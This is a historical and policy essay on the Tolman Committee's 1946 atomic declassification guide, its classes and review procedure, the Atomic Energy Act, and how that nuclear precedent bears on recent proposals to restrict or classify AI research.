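# The Tolman Committee's 1945–46 atomic declassification guide as a model for AI information control

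## The committee and its rules for sorting atomic information

The Tolman Committee's declassification guide, dated 30 March 1946, was the first topic-by-topic list that American officials used to decide which of the Second World War's atomic secrets scientists could publish. Seven scientists of the Manhattan Project, the program that built the atomic bomb, worked out its rules at the request of the project's commander, Major General Leslie Groves. People who decide what AI research to publish face a related problem, because the same finding can advance science and help someone build something dangerous. The guide is an early attempt to sort such findings.

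Information is classified when a government officially makes it secret, and declassified when the government formally decides to allow its publication. The Department of Energy's *Drawing Back the Curtain of Secrecy* (1999), a public list of past declassification decisions, distinguishes information (a fact, a number, a method) from the documents that contain it. Declassifying a fact does not declassify every report that contains it, because a report may also contain other facts that are still secret. This distinction matters here because the Tolman Committee sorted topics, while the project's staff released documents one at a time.

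### Wartime secrecy and the Smyth Report

Inside the Manhattan Project, all atomic information was secret from the moment anyone produced it. Arvin Quist points out in *Security Classification of Information* that officials therefore gave little thought to the principles of secrecy until near the end of the war, when they began to consider releasing some of it.

Efforts to withhold results began before the project did. In early 1939, when some physicists in the United States first realised that a bomb might be possible, they proposed that colleagues hold back results on nuclear fission. Another chapter of Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes one version of the plan, in which authors would submit papers to establish priority but ask the journal to delay printing them. Editors agreed, but the plan failed that year because of poor communications and disagreement among the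 scientists. A second attempt, still voluntary, succeeded by mid-1940. Quist notes in *Declassifying Classified Information* that the military had disclaimed any interest in controlling such work.

That changed when the Army took over the bomb project in June 1942. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that President Roosevelt's authorization three months earlier had called for "absolute secrecy", which officials came to treat as a mandate to hide even the existence of a secret project. Groves divided the work into compartments so that people learned only what their own jobs required. The secrecy extended to members of Congress. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to strike down the project's budget unless the Secretary of War explained what the money was for, but Engel got no explanation.

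This regime could not survive the use of the bomb. Hiroshima revealed that a fission weapon worked. Groves told Congress in October 1945 that this was the big secret and one "that we could not keep quiet". Harold Urey, a chemist who had led much of the uranium work, told a Senate hearing that after the explosion any country could proceed with confidence, while the Americans had had to follow many lines of research and abandon many of them.

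According to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from the Department of Energy's technical information office (OSTI), project officials began planning in early 1944 for the day of the announcement and thought that releasing selected information would make the rest easier to protect. Groves commissioned Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, to write an official account for the public. The Smyth Report came out on 11 or 12 August 1945 (accounts differ by a day), just after the bombing of Nagasaki. It gave citizens a basis for judging atomic policy and set a boundary for project staff, who could discuss only what it contained. Smyth wrote in the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* that secrecy had affected both the report's detail and its emphasis.

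The decision to publish the Smyth Report was close. At a meeting in the office of the Secretary of War on 2 August, members of the British delegation resisted strongly, and the final choice fell to President Truman. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, came to accept publication and estimated that the report would save a foreign government no more than three months. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later called the release a serious, though authorized, breach of security. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that using the bomb had disclosed half of the scientific secrets and the Smyth Report half of the remainder, leaving only engineering know-how. These informed guesses differ on how much the report gave away.

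Tolman and Smyth had drafted rules for what could go into it. The rules came under three headings, each with two alternatives:

- **I. Value.** The item was important to a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole, or it was of real scientific interest and likely to help American researchers.
- **II. Existing knowledge.** Competent scientists generally knew it already, or they could deduce or guess it from what they knew plus the news that the project had succeeded.
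- **III. Bearing on the bomb.** It had no real bearing on making atomic bombs, or a group of 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

A separate exclusion kept the actual construction of a bomb out of the report altogether.

It is not entirely clear how the headings combine. Quist reads the rules as requiring one condition from each, but the text that Quist quotes joins heading I to heading II with "and", and heading II to heading III with "or". If an item had to pass under both II and III, the test of the 15 scientists would rarely have changed the result, since 15 scientists with a year and a laboratory could presumably establish almost anything that their peers already knew or could guess. If passing under either was enough, a fact that nobody outside the project knew could still qualify, provided that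 such a team could establish it. The "or" reading seems likelier because it gives the test a purpose.

On either reading, Tolman and Smyth measured a secret by the effort needed to rediscover it, and their ceiling for release was 15 person-years of academic work. Release rules for atomic information therefore existed before the Tolman Committee. Its members added a guide, a standing list of topics that other people could apply to thousands of documents they had not written.

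### The committee's appointment and charge

Groves meant the Smyth Report to be the last disclosure for a while. In the foreword, he warned readers not to ask for more and said that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without authorization would face penalties under the Espionage Act. Scientists on the project still wanted more openness and freedom of research, and industrial contractors pressed the Army to declassify reports of their own wartime work. Congress, meanwhile, was slow to pass an atomic energy law, so Groves needed an interim system.

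Groves appointed the Committee on Declassification on 2 November 1945. The date comes from the Los Alamos physicist John Manley, who helped to run the resulting system and described it in *Physics Today* in November 1950. The chairman was Richard C. Tolman, a physical chemist at the California Institute of Technology and a scientific adviser to Groves. The other six had run or advised most of the technical project:

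- Arthur Compton headed the plutonium project.
- Ernest Lawrence headed the electromagnetic process for enriching uranium, that is, for raising its share of the isotope that fissions most readily.
- Harold Urey headed enrichment by all other methods.
- J. Robert Oppenheimer headed the development of the weapon itself.
- Frank Spedding headed the preparation of uranium metal.
- Robert Bacher was an expert on the weapons.

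Quist doubts that any later classification committee matched this expertise. The people judging what to release had also largely produced it, and as scientists they had their own reasons to favour publication. A subcommittee under S. L. Warren advised on biology and medicine.

OSTI lists Lieutenant Colonel John Ruhoff instead of Compton. The first report seems to settle the matter, since Quist's citation of it includes Compton among seven authors. Manley identifies Ruhoff as the nonvoting secretary, and Compton missed the first meeting, in Pasadena on 13 and 14 November. This may explain OSTI's list.

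Groves put four questions to the committee. The first two were to what extent the Army should declassify information from the project, and by what detailed rules. The other two were to what extent qualified people and organizations could receive information that remained secret, and by what detailed rules. Half of the charge was thus about controlled sharing of secrets, a problem that the wartime compartments had made acute.

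The committee delivered its first report on 17 November 1945, barely two weeks after its appointment. (Wellerstein's catalogue dates it to 11 November, which cannot be right if the first meeting began on the 13th.) In late December the members met representatives of 12 corporations that had played major roles in the project, and on the 29th they met Groves. Their second report followed on 20 January 1946, according to both Manley and Quist. OSTI dates it to February, perhaps confusing it with a press statement of the committee's recommendations issued on 4 February. The third and last report is dated 21 June 1946, when the guide was already in use. The government declassified all three only in the 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tolman Reports on Declassification Now Online*.

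### What the committee believed about secrecy

Manley called the first report the foundation of declassification policy, and its statement of general philosophy contains most of the argument. The committee held that national welfare and national security do not conflict in the long run. It recognized that someone who cared only about welfare might release nearly everything at once, while someone who took a superficial view of security might release very little. But the members did not believe that concealing scientific information could add to American security over any long period, and they had "no doubt" that in two decades the country would be strongest in both welfare and security if science developed freely.

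The committee thought that if war was likely within five or ten years, there were probably good reasons to keep close control of much scientific information. But it warned that such control "would weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps 20 years on.

So the case for secrecy depended on a forecast of war, which the committee left to others, and on how badly secrecy would slow American science. The statement of philosophy contains no figure for either. Manley attributes the members' confidence to their wartime experience of working under great pressure to fill gaps in basic knowledge that existed despite the country's strong prewar science. A nation that stopped filling such gaps, or stopped training people who could, would be less prepared for the next emergency.

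Rivals read published papers too, so openness strengthens a country relative to its rivals only if that country makes better use of what everyone can read. The committee did not argue in its statement that the United States would. By 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the project, was explicitly asking whether releasing information outside its main categories would help the American program more than a potential enemy's.

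Manley stresses that the committee was deciding only what to do with information the Manhattan Project had accumulated, and never tried to set policy for science in general. Its members tacitly assumed that large areas of research with no direct contact with atomic energy would stay free of secrecy rules.

### The criteria for and against release

From this philosophy the committee derived two sets of criteria. Eight were positive, meaning reasons to release an item:

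1. Release would advance science in general.
2. It would advance nuclear science outside the military field.
3. It would advance military nuclear science.
4. It would advance technology in general.
5. It would advance civilian nuclear technology.
6. It would advance military nuclear technology.
7. People outside the project already knew the substance of it.
8. Others could readily obtain it by theory or minor experiments.

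Three were negative, meaning reasons to withhold it:

1. Release would endanger the military security of the United States.
2. It would weaken the American position in international discussions.
3. It would harm the government's patent position.

The committee counted military progress as a reason to publish because the country's own weapons scientists also learn from open papers and open criticism. The same item could therefore count for publication, as a help to American military science, and against it, as a danger to American military security.

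Positive criteria 7 and 8 instead concern how little secrecy would achieve, whatever the merits of the information. Criterion 8 clearly derives from the Smyth Report's test, but the committee dropped Tolman and Smyth's figures of 15 scientists and a year, so a reviewer now had to decide what counted as "minor" experimentation. The new wording also sounds stricter, since a year's work by 15 people is hardly minor.

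The members considered and rejected two further criteria. One would have favoured releasing information "that cannot be kept secret", and the other would have counted against a release that failed to give fair credit to different workers. Quist records these decisions but not the reasoning. The first rejection fits a rule in the 1946 guidance, which the Department of Energy reproduces, that unapproved publication of secret project information did not authorize anyone to declassify or reprint it. An item counted as known only to the extent that legitimate publications had revealed it, so a mention in the Smyth Report did not permit an author to go beyond what Smyth had disclosed.

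The committee expected the balance among the criteria to shift as officials gained experience in declassification, as general knowledge and the state of the art in the field advanced, and as the international situation and the government's own policy changed. Decisions to withhold information in 1946 were therefore provisional.

### Three classes of information

The committee applied the criteria by sorting topics into three classes. According to Manley, the positive criteria clearly outweighed the negative in Class I, the two were fairly close in Class II, and the negative clearly prevailed in Class III.

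| Class | When to release | What it covered | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Immediately | Basic science with little direct application to weapons or to producing their materials | Fluorine chemistry; elementary chain-reactor theory; most medical research |
| II | At a date that depends on how likely and how near war seems | Science and technology of great value to research or peacetime industry, but with a direct bearing on weapons or production | Nuclear characteristics of certain critical isotopes; operation of production plants; theories of weapon efficiency |
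| III | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic warfare | Information of immediate military use and, for the most part, little scientific or peacetime value | Weapon design; production data; stockpiles |

The forecast of war determined when Class II information could be released. The committee wanted the world to have this information eventually, but it would stay secret until the outlook improved. In *Declassifying Classified Information*, Quist summarises the standard as withholding the information even though the risks and benefits are about equal.

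Project authorities could consider items in Class I and Class II, but the committee put production capacity, output and stockpiles in Class III so that the President and Congress would decide whether to disclose military policy. It did not explain how anyone was to bring such an item before them. Manley found the procedure still obscure in 1950. He recalled that when Senator McMahon proposed discussing whether it was wise to release stockpile figures, a remark from the President quickly ended the matter.

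### Plutonium and some harder cases

The committee drew up a list of a dozen or so "classified substances", including most of the elements with an atomic number of 90 or above. It then considered the chemistry, metallurgy, physics, nuclear physics and technology of each one separately, rather than assigning whole subjects to a class. Manley does not print the list, but plutonium was almost certainly on it, since it is element 94 and was the explosive material of the Nagasaki bomb.

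Suppose a project chemist wanted to publish a paper on the compounds that plutonium forms with oxygen. The chemistry, metallurgy and ordinary physics of a listed substance generally fell in Class I. The paper would advance general science and give a foreign bomb designer little help in making a weapon. If the chemist added a measurement of how readily a plutonium nucleus fissions when a neutron strikes it, that measurement would probably fall in Class II, as most nuclear characteristics did. It might be just as interesting to science, but a designer needs such numbers to work out how much plutonium a bomb requires. The committee divided technology between Class II and Class III. The theory and operation of production units, such as the production reactors, went into Class II, and figures for their output went into Class III. An output figure has almost no scientific value, and a rival could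 use it to estimate how many bombs the United States could build.

Even in chemistry, the permission had limits. For example, the 1946 guidance allowed authors to publish the details of fission-product chemistry only if they omitted any reference to separation processes, the steps by which the project extracted plutonium from irradiated uranium. A paper otherwise in Class I could therefore fall outside it by mentioning these processes.

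A subject's benefits could outweigh its connection to the bomb. The committee put fluorine chemistry and manufacture in Class I because of their great importance to industry, even though the gaseous diffusion plants enriched uranium in the form of a fluorine compound, uranium hexafluoride. It also recommended releasing elementary reactor theory and the general characteristics of small reactors, partly in the hope that others might build some.

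The committee's decision to put theories of weapon efficiency in Class II is more surprising. Efficiency is the share of the nuclear material that fissions before the bomb blows itself apart, so the subject seems to belong with weapon design in Class III. Manley gives no reason for the choice, but the definition of Class II implies that the members saw some lasting value in the theories for science or national welfare. Their decision to put stockpile figures in Class III is much easier to justify.

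The committee made all of these placements by judgment. It gave its criteria no numerical weights, and eight reasons on one side did not automatically outweigh three on the other, since a serious danger to military security could outweigh everything else. Two people could agree on how every criterion applied to a measurement and still classify it differently because they disagreed about how much scientific progress was worth a given military risk, or how soon war might come. Wellerstein credits the committee with replacing the black-and-white wartime view of secrets with one that recognised shades of gray. The members accepted that sorting information would always take judgment, and they wanted working scientists, whom they called Responsible Reviewers, to exercise it document by document.

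## The review procedure and what it released

Groves had not asked the committee to design a review procedure, but Manley recalls that the members considered one quite important. Groves approved their recommendations on 12 March 1946, and President Truman also cleared them. The first guide was dated 30 March, a declassification office opened at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in April, and a manual of procedures followed on 1 May.

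The guide was secret, because a list of what reviewers must withhold amounts to an outline of the project. According to Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, the committee therefore wanted each reviewer to receive only the part covering their own field. The project ended up with six separate guides by Quist's count, while OSTI counts four by the end of March.

### One paper's path

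Suppose the chemist with the paper on plutonium oxides submitted it in the summer of 1946. The laboratory's director read it first and considered whether the guide allowed its release and whether publication would hurt the government's patent position. If the paper passed, the director chose a Responsible Reviewer in the same field from one of the major project laboratories. The reviewer checked the paper in detail against the guide and the Army's patent regulations. If the director and reviewer agreed that the paper could be released, the director sent a recommendation to the District Declassification Officer in Oak Ridge, who made the final decision. If they disagreed, a more senior scientist resolved the disagreement.

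The committee intended the Responsible Reviewer to carry the main responsibility. It gave the central office a duty to promote the release of papers as well as to check them, and in its second report it wanted the office to ask directors for useful material they had not submitted. Papers meant for publication or industry would take priority over old files. An Army officer, rather than the scientific reviewer, handled business letters and other nontechnical documents.

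The first serious dispute was about items the guide did not mention. The Army at first applied the guide "rigidly", blocking any item not specifically listed as releasable. Several scientists objected that the committee had meant to give broad guidance and leave the details to reviewers. They complained to Colonel K. D. Nichols, the project's District Engineer, and soon won.

The Tolman Committee's members were too busy to keep settling such questions, so on 31 July 1946 Groves set up a Committee of Senior Responsible Reviewers. Its members were Warren Johnson for reactors, Willard Libby for gaseous diffusion, Robert Thornton for electromagnetic separation and Manley for weapons. They first met in Berkeley in mid-August. In their report to Groves they gave the opinion that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information", and that trying to do so even for a year or two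 harmed the national welfare. The Tolman Committee had refused nine months earlier to make "cannot be kept secret" a criterion for release, but the reviewers running its system now held a similar view.

### Cases the guide could not settle

Manley's article is most useful on the papers reviewers disputed. A measurement that would have looked like ordinary curiosity from a university could look like part of a weapons program if it came from Los Alamos. Some reviewers would withhold such a measurement because the laboratory's interest in it showed where American work was heading. Others answered that a rival could see a useful measurement's value without the laboratory's name. Manley noticed that in these arguments reviewers often assumed a rival would follow nearly the same route to the bomb as the Americans had, which nobody could prove or disprove.

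When the project's research was being collected in the *National Nuclear Energy Series*, some people argued that facts harmless on their own did more damage in one volume than scattered across many. Manley conceded that a compilation would help a competitor, but thought that any reasonably active competitor would make its own.

Reviewers also argued about whether to release more precise measurements of quantities that were already public. Suppose physicists knew a nuclear constant to within 10 percent before the war, and the project had since measured it to within 2 percent. The approximate value was already public, which favored release, but the better figure might save a bomb designer some experiments. Releasing it would also show which value the project accepted. Manley found these debates "frequently fruitless".

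The last case concerned what Manley called the "buffer area". A secret result may follow from a series of steps that don't individually need to be secret, and a reviewer has to decide how many of them to withhold. People mostly agreed on the central core of secrets, but the width of the buffer around it depended on who was judging.

In each of these cases, the possible danger depended on where a fact came from, what it appeared alongside, how exact it was or what it led to, rather than on its topic. A guide organized by topic could not capture this. That is a good reason for the committee to have relied on reviewers, but it also means that the results depended heavily on who the reviewers were.

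### What came out, and what got stuck

The project declassified about 500 documents by the end of 1946. Many outside scientists dismissed this as insignificant, according to OSTI, although the reviewers had spent much of their effort studying the technical categories and preparing guides. In 1947, under the Atomic Energy Commission, about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000. That share is high partly because directors had presumably held back most of what they expected reviewers to reject. It is therefore a poor measure of how much of the project's information stayed secret.

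The Commission made a larger change on 17 September 1948, when it officially recognized unclassified areas of research. Laboratory directors could release papers in those areas without sending them through the declassification system. The areas were mostly those of the committee's Class I, along with the chemistry and physics of most elements with atomic numbers below 90. Manley described such work as "born declassified". Of the 1,250 papers declassified in 1949, 60 percent went out without passing through the central authority. In January 1946, the Tolman Committee had recommended releasing a few whole fields, and Manley blamed the delay on a "panicky attitude" after the war toward anything connected with the atom.

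Papers about policy fared much worse than technical papers, which got a definite answer for "reasonably definite reasons". Manley illustrated the actual review route with a hypothetical project employee who writes a general article on the atomic or hydrogen bomb, leaving out all classified information. The Office of Classification checks the technical content. Then as many as ten offices and divisions of the Commission comment, but none of them decides. The commissioners may send the article back for changes, or on to a congressional committee, the military and the State Department. If these still disagree, it goes to the President. The public could therefore learn a good deal of nuclear chemistry but heard little from insiders about the decisions that most affected it.

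Officials could also use the system to withhold information for the wrong reasons. In 1947 and 1948 Commission officials told their classification staff not to declassify documents on radiation experiments that the Manhattan Project had carried out on people. According to Quist, the reasons they gave included public relations, lawsuits and "administrative embarrassment". None of these was among the committee's negative criteria, and the committee had put most medical research in Class I.

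### The stricter test in the law

While the reviewers were setting up their system, Congress was writing a much stricter rule. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, introduced in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, legislators found that line hard to draw, and news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada strengthened the case for tight control. The Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, created the category of Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power.

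Information that fits this definition is born secret, even if a private citizen with no government connection works it out. The government has gone to court only once to enforce this against a private party that would not comply. In 1979 it won a preliminary injunction to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

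The Act's test for release also differed from the committee's. Under the committee's rules, a large benefit to science could outweigh a small military risk. The 1946 Act let the Commission release Restricted Data only if it could do so "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". Taken literally, this meant that any harm to security would block publication, however great the benefit. The Commission's second Director of Classification indicated that it was hard to conclude that releasing an item would do no harm at all.

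In practice the Commission reaffirmed the committee's policy and kept weighing both sides. It had some basis for this in the same Act, which required it to encourage the spread of scientific information. The 1948 change gave it further basis, because the Commission justified that change by saying that a considerable amount of research was not Restricted Data in the first place.

Congress relaxed the test in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which permits release "without undue risk". This standard accepts some risk from publication, so it is much closer to the committee's balancing. Industry wanted to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology abroad. In April 1955 the Commission began to release most information on civilian reactors, and by 1960 nearly all the technology for isolating and handling plutonium was unclassified, even though it is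 also useful for making weapons. The committee had expected information of this kind to wait until war looked less likely, but much of it came out in the middle of the Cold War for commercial and diplomatic reasons.

### A schedule for telling other countries

The 1946 Act also barred any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective international safeguards existed. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, had already publicly proposed such safeguards, under which an international authority would own the world's uranium, production plants and stockpiles of fissionable material. The report used the committee's classes to plan what the United States would disclose.

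The Acheson–Lilienthal Report refers to a report of "December, 1945" by the Manhattan District's Committee on Declassification, which is almost certainly the Tolman Committee's work. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report lists the same seven members and describes the same three classes, and Oppenheimer belonged to both the committee and the board that wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The date is puzzling because none of the committee's three reports is dated December. The board may have seen a revised version or got the month wrong.

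Barnard and his colleagues went through the classes to see what other governments would need to know to discuss the plan at the United Nations. Much of this information was already public or in Class I. The rest made up perhaps a third of the items in Class II, and was mostly theoretical and descriptive, with almost no practical know-how. The new authority would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge when governments set it up, production technology when it was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb last. Under this plan, the timing of release depended on progress toward international control instead of on a forecast of war.

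The officials who oversaw the study, including Groves, estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a well-equipped country that could otherwise build atomic weapons in five. Barnard and colleagues thought no reliable estimate was possible. They accepted the risk because the American lead also depended on uranium, factories and experience, which the disclosures would not transfer. The plan failed, so nobody followed its disclosure schedule.

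### What the Soviet Union learned, and how

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, less than three and a half years after the guide appeared. Whether this means the secrecy achieved very little depends on how Soviet scientists got their information.

The Soviets got much of their information from official publications. The Princeton historian Michael Gordin, speaking at the Carnegie Council (2010), argued that open sources supplied most of what they needed, including how many plants to build, the basic order of the processes and a primer for factory workers. Soviet officials translated the Smyth Report, distributed it widely and also learned from what it left out.

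Two spies at Los Alamos, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately gave the Soviets more specific information. They reported that plutonium would not work in a simple gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of material into another, and needed implosion, in which explosives squeeze the material inward from all sides. The first Soviet bomb used this design. Few people in the Soviet program were allowed to see the stolen papers, and many Soviet physicists did not learn how much their country had stolen until the late 1980s.

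Historians disagree about how much the stolen material contained. Gordin describes the implosion information as a basic idea without dimensions or formulas, which the Soviets had to work out themselves. David Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet project, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Fuchs probably gave a rather detailed description, and that the Soviets copied the American design to save time. Manley could not test the assumption that a rival would follow the American route, but on this evidence it was largely correct.

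They disagree less about how much time spying saved. Holloway believes it cut months or even years from the Soviet program, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), and the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. Gordin thinks the Soviets would have taken "not much longer" to succeed without it.

Wellerstein, the third historian, is more relevant to why officials published at all. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on all three historians' books, cites him as saying that officials felt the Soviets could easily get most of the Smyth Report's contents anyway. It also quotes Gordin's view that Groves's critics were "more right than wrong" about the report. Groves worried about the most advanced technical secrets, while the critics saw how much time a rival could save by knowing the general outline.

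Gordin concluded in the 2010 talk that "information control doesn't work" and that governments should control uranium instead. Uranium was the Soviet bottleneck because Groves had bought up most of the known supply. But *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* makes a good case that controls on uranium and information depended on each other. The Soviets' poor ore was better suited to making plutonium than to enriching uranium, and a plutonium bomb required the implosion design. By leaking that design, Fuchs and Hall weakened the control on uranium.

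Withholding a result seems to have worked in at least one case. In 1940 American physicists held back a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and gave up on graphite. According to Quist, they turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it for key experiments.

None of this directly tests the guide. The Smyth Report came out before the committee existed, and the most important spying happened in 1944 and 1945. Oscar Seborer, the subject of The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946, so at most the end of his spying overlapped with the guide. The committee and its reviewers also had to decide what to protect without knowing what the Soviets already had. Even the Manhattan District's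 official history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, wrongly claimed that investigators had prevented any substantial loss of information.

Fuchs passed on ideas about the hydrogen bomb in 1948, two years after the guide took effect. But the guide could not have stopped a spy, because it was a set of rules on what honest scientists could publish.

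A fairer test would be whether the Soviets struggled with what the guide withheld. The committee had put the operation of production plants in Class II, and Holloway reports that the Soviet program had some of its worst delays in this area. Problems with the first production reactor shut it down for a year, and the Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Secrecy about American plants may have contributed to these delays. But Soviet engineers were building such plants for the first time, in a country that the war had devastated, and might have had the same trouble with much better information.

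## Proposals to control AI research on the nuclear precedent

A few researchers have proposed that governments restrict AI research roughly as the United States restricts nuclear research. They usually cite the Atomic Energy Act as precedent, especially its doctrine that some information is "born secret."

The name "Tolman" does not occur in any of four recent works that apply nuclear secrecy to AI: *Governing AI R&D* by Mark and Scher (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* by Scher (2026), and *AI "Born Secret"?* by Zhang and Henderson. The word "declassification" occurs only in *Governing AI R&D*, where it mostly refers to the Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher cite a 2002 edition of the Department of Energy's list of declassification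 decisions, which starts in 1946, but they don't mention the committee behind the first guide.

The guide is therefore not an established model for AI policy. Support for using even the Atomic Energy Act as a model may be narrower than it appears from the four works, because Aaron Scher wrote or co-wrote three of them. Scher is on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for an international halt to developing superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every cognitive task.

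### Why restrict research as well as chips

Governments could try to control AI through its hardware alone. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on this. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor runs above 10^22.

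But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 operations today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and runs that small need no approval under the treaty. Progress can also come suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for about two years of progress by itself.

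The treaty's drafters call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they conclude that limits on chips would not last without it.

### What the proposals would restrict

The treaty would restrict four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites that inspectors could miss, better ways to make AI chips, and better chip designs. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay unrestricted unless it advanced general abilities. A Research Controls division in the coalition's technical body would label restricted work either "controlled", meaning that governments monitor it, or "prohibited". In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change these boundaries immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, approved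 it.

Like the Tolman Committee, the division would sort research by topic. But the committee sorted existing results, whereas the treaty would stop people from doing prohibited research and forbid governments to fund, teach or publish it.

The question of later release arises mainly for controlled research and for accidental discoveries, which each government would have to report and contain, since experiments that nobody has run leave little to release. The draft treaty has no test for when to publish a result that the coalition has withheld, though the division could redraw its categories and the parties would hold a review conference every three years. The agreement as a whole would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. This is similar to the committee's condition for Class III, a real reduction in the threat of atomic warfare. The draft suggests signs that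 the danger has passed, such as a years-long record of success in alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend.

Scher lists 28 methods governments could use to check compliance with such restrictions. In one, AI companies and other high-risk groups would submit their results before publication to an international verification body, which might use automated classifiers to speed up its review. Scher deliberately leaves open which research to restrict and offers no rule for later release.

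This proposal is the closest to the 1946 procedure, but its verification body would only look for violations, whereas the declassification office at Oak Ridge was also supposed to promote release. Reviewers who are held responsible for every dangerous paper they approve, and get no credit for the useful ones, will presumably reject too many.

Mark and Scher analyze a policy closer to the Atomic Energy Act, under which a US agency would classify sensitive AI research even if it came from a private company or a university. They do not list which topics would be classified. Congress would have to choose the agency and give it this power, because the Supreme Court now requires clear authorization before an agency decides questions of major economic or political significance, and no existing agency has that authorization.

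Of the three proposals, only Mark and Scher's would let researchers publish their findings once the government had declassified them. The declassification procedure "could mirror" the one in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. This suggests that the government would use the Act's test of "undue risk", but Mark and Scher don't explain how an official would apply it to an algorithm.

Some proponents of controls on AI research want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of the federal rulemaking process, because AI methods could change before an agency finished it. A major rule can require up to 90 days of review, at least 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review. If the agency also wants to collect information from companies, approval can take up to 208 days. The exemption would remove the public's main opportunity to object before a rule took effect.

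### The First Amendment problem

A government order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, and American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from printing a classified defense study. Under this standard, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

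Mark and Scher conclude that a ban on publishing AI research would survive a court challenge only with hard evidence of harm. When a judge blocked *The Progressive*'s article in 1979, people already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. They write that, as of September 2025, nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and no clear precedent allowed a court to restrain speech because of a speculative risk, even an existential one. They therefore advise lawmakers to avoid blanket bans on research.

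The strength of the protection probably depends on the kind of information. Training algorithms are likely to count as speech, because people write, read and discuss them. The main authority for this is a case about Snuffle, an encryption program whose author, Bernstein, challenged the government's demand for an export license. The courts treated the program's source code, the version that people read, as speech. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that a machine runs. Mark and Scher think that model weights are more like object code, because people don't explain ideas to each other by going through trillions of numbers. Their view is a prediction, since the Bernstein ruling does not bind other courts and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

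Licensing the release of models would also be easier to justify legally than classifying research. Courts can accept a licensing scheme that has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and that requires the government to justify any refusal. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that a licensing law could address harms that have not happened yet. If they are right, the government could stop a company from releasing a model more easily than it could stop a professor from publishing its training method.

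The Tolman Committee sorted files that the government already controlled. Most AI research, however, starts in companies and universities, where authors or their employers can publish unless somebody has the legal power to stop them. A government laboratory or an AI company could adopt a guide like the committee's for its own staff. To impose one on everybody else, Congress would need to pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act, whose born-secret doctrine the Supreme Court has never reviewed.

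### When a model could be born secret

The Atomic Energy Act may already cover one kind of AI output. Zhang and Henderson of Princeton argue that if a model produced instructions for building a nuclear bomb, its answer could be Restricted Data even if every fact in it came from a public source. They rely on the government's argument in the *Progressive* case that the danger lay in presenting certain concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

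Manley's reviewers had the same argument about compilations, and Manley replied that a competitor would make its own. AI weakens this reply because a capable model could compile the information for people who would never have managed it themselves.

Zhang and Henderson also ask when the model itself, rather than its answers, could be secret. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter what it produces, so perhaps only the answers would be born secret. If the company publishes the weights, filtering becomes extremely difficult. The weights, or at least those that encode the nuclear information, might then be born secret as soon as training encodes it, and the company could not take back the published file.

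A company's own warnings might count against it under the Act, which punishes people who communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. According to Zhang and Henderson, the judge in 1979 appeared to treat the second condition as met once the government had shown that the article could do harm. They point out that the AI company Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that models were getting substantially closer to posing real risks in areas that include nuclear weapons. Prosecutors could cite such a statement as proof that a company knew the danger. This would give companies a reason to withhold details about capabilities that the public and the government would want to know.

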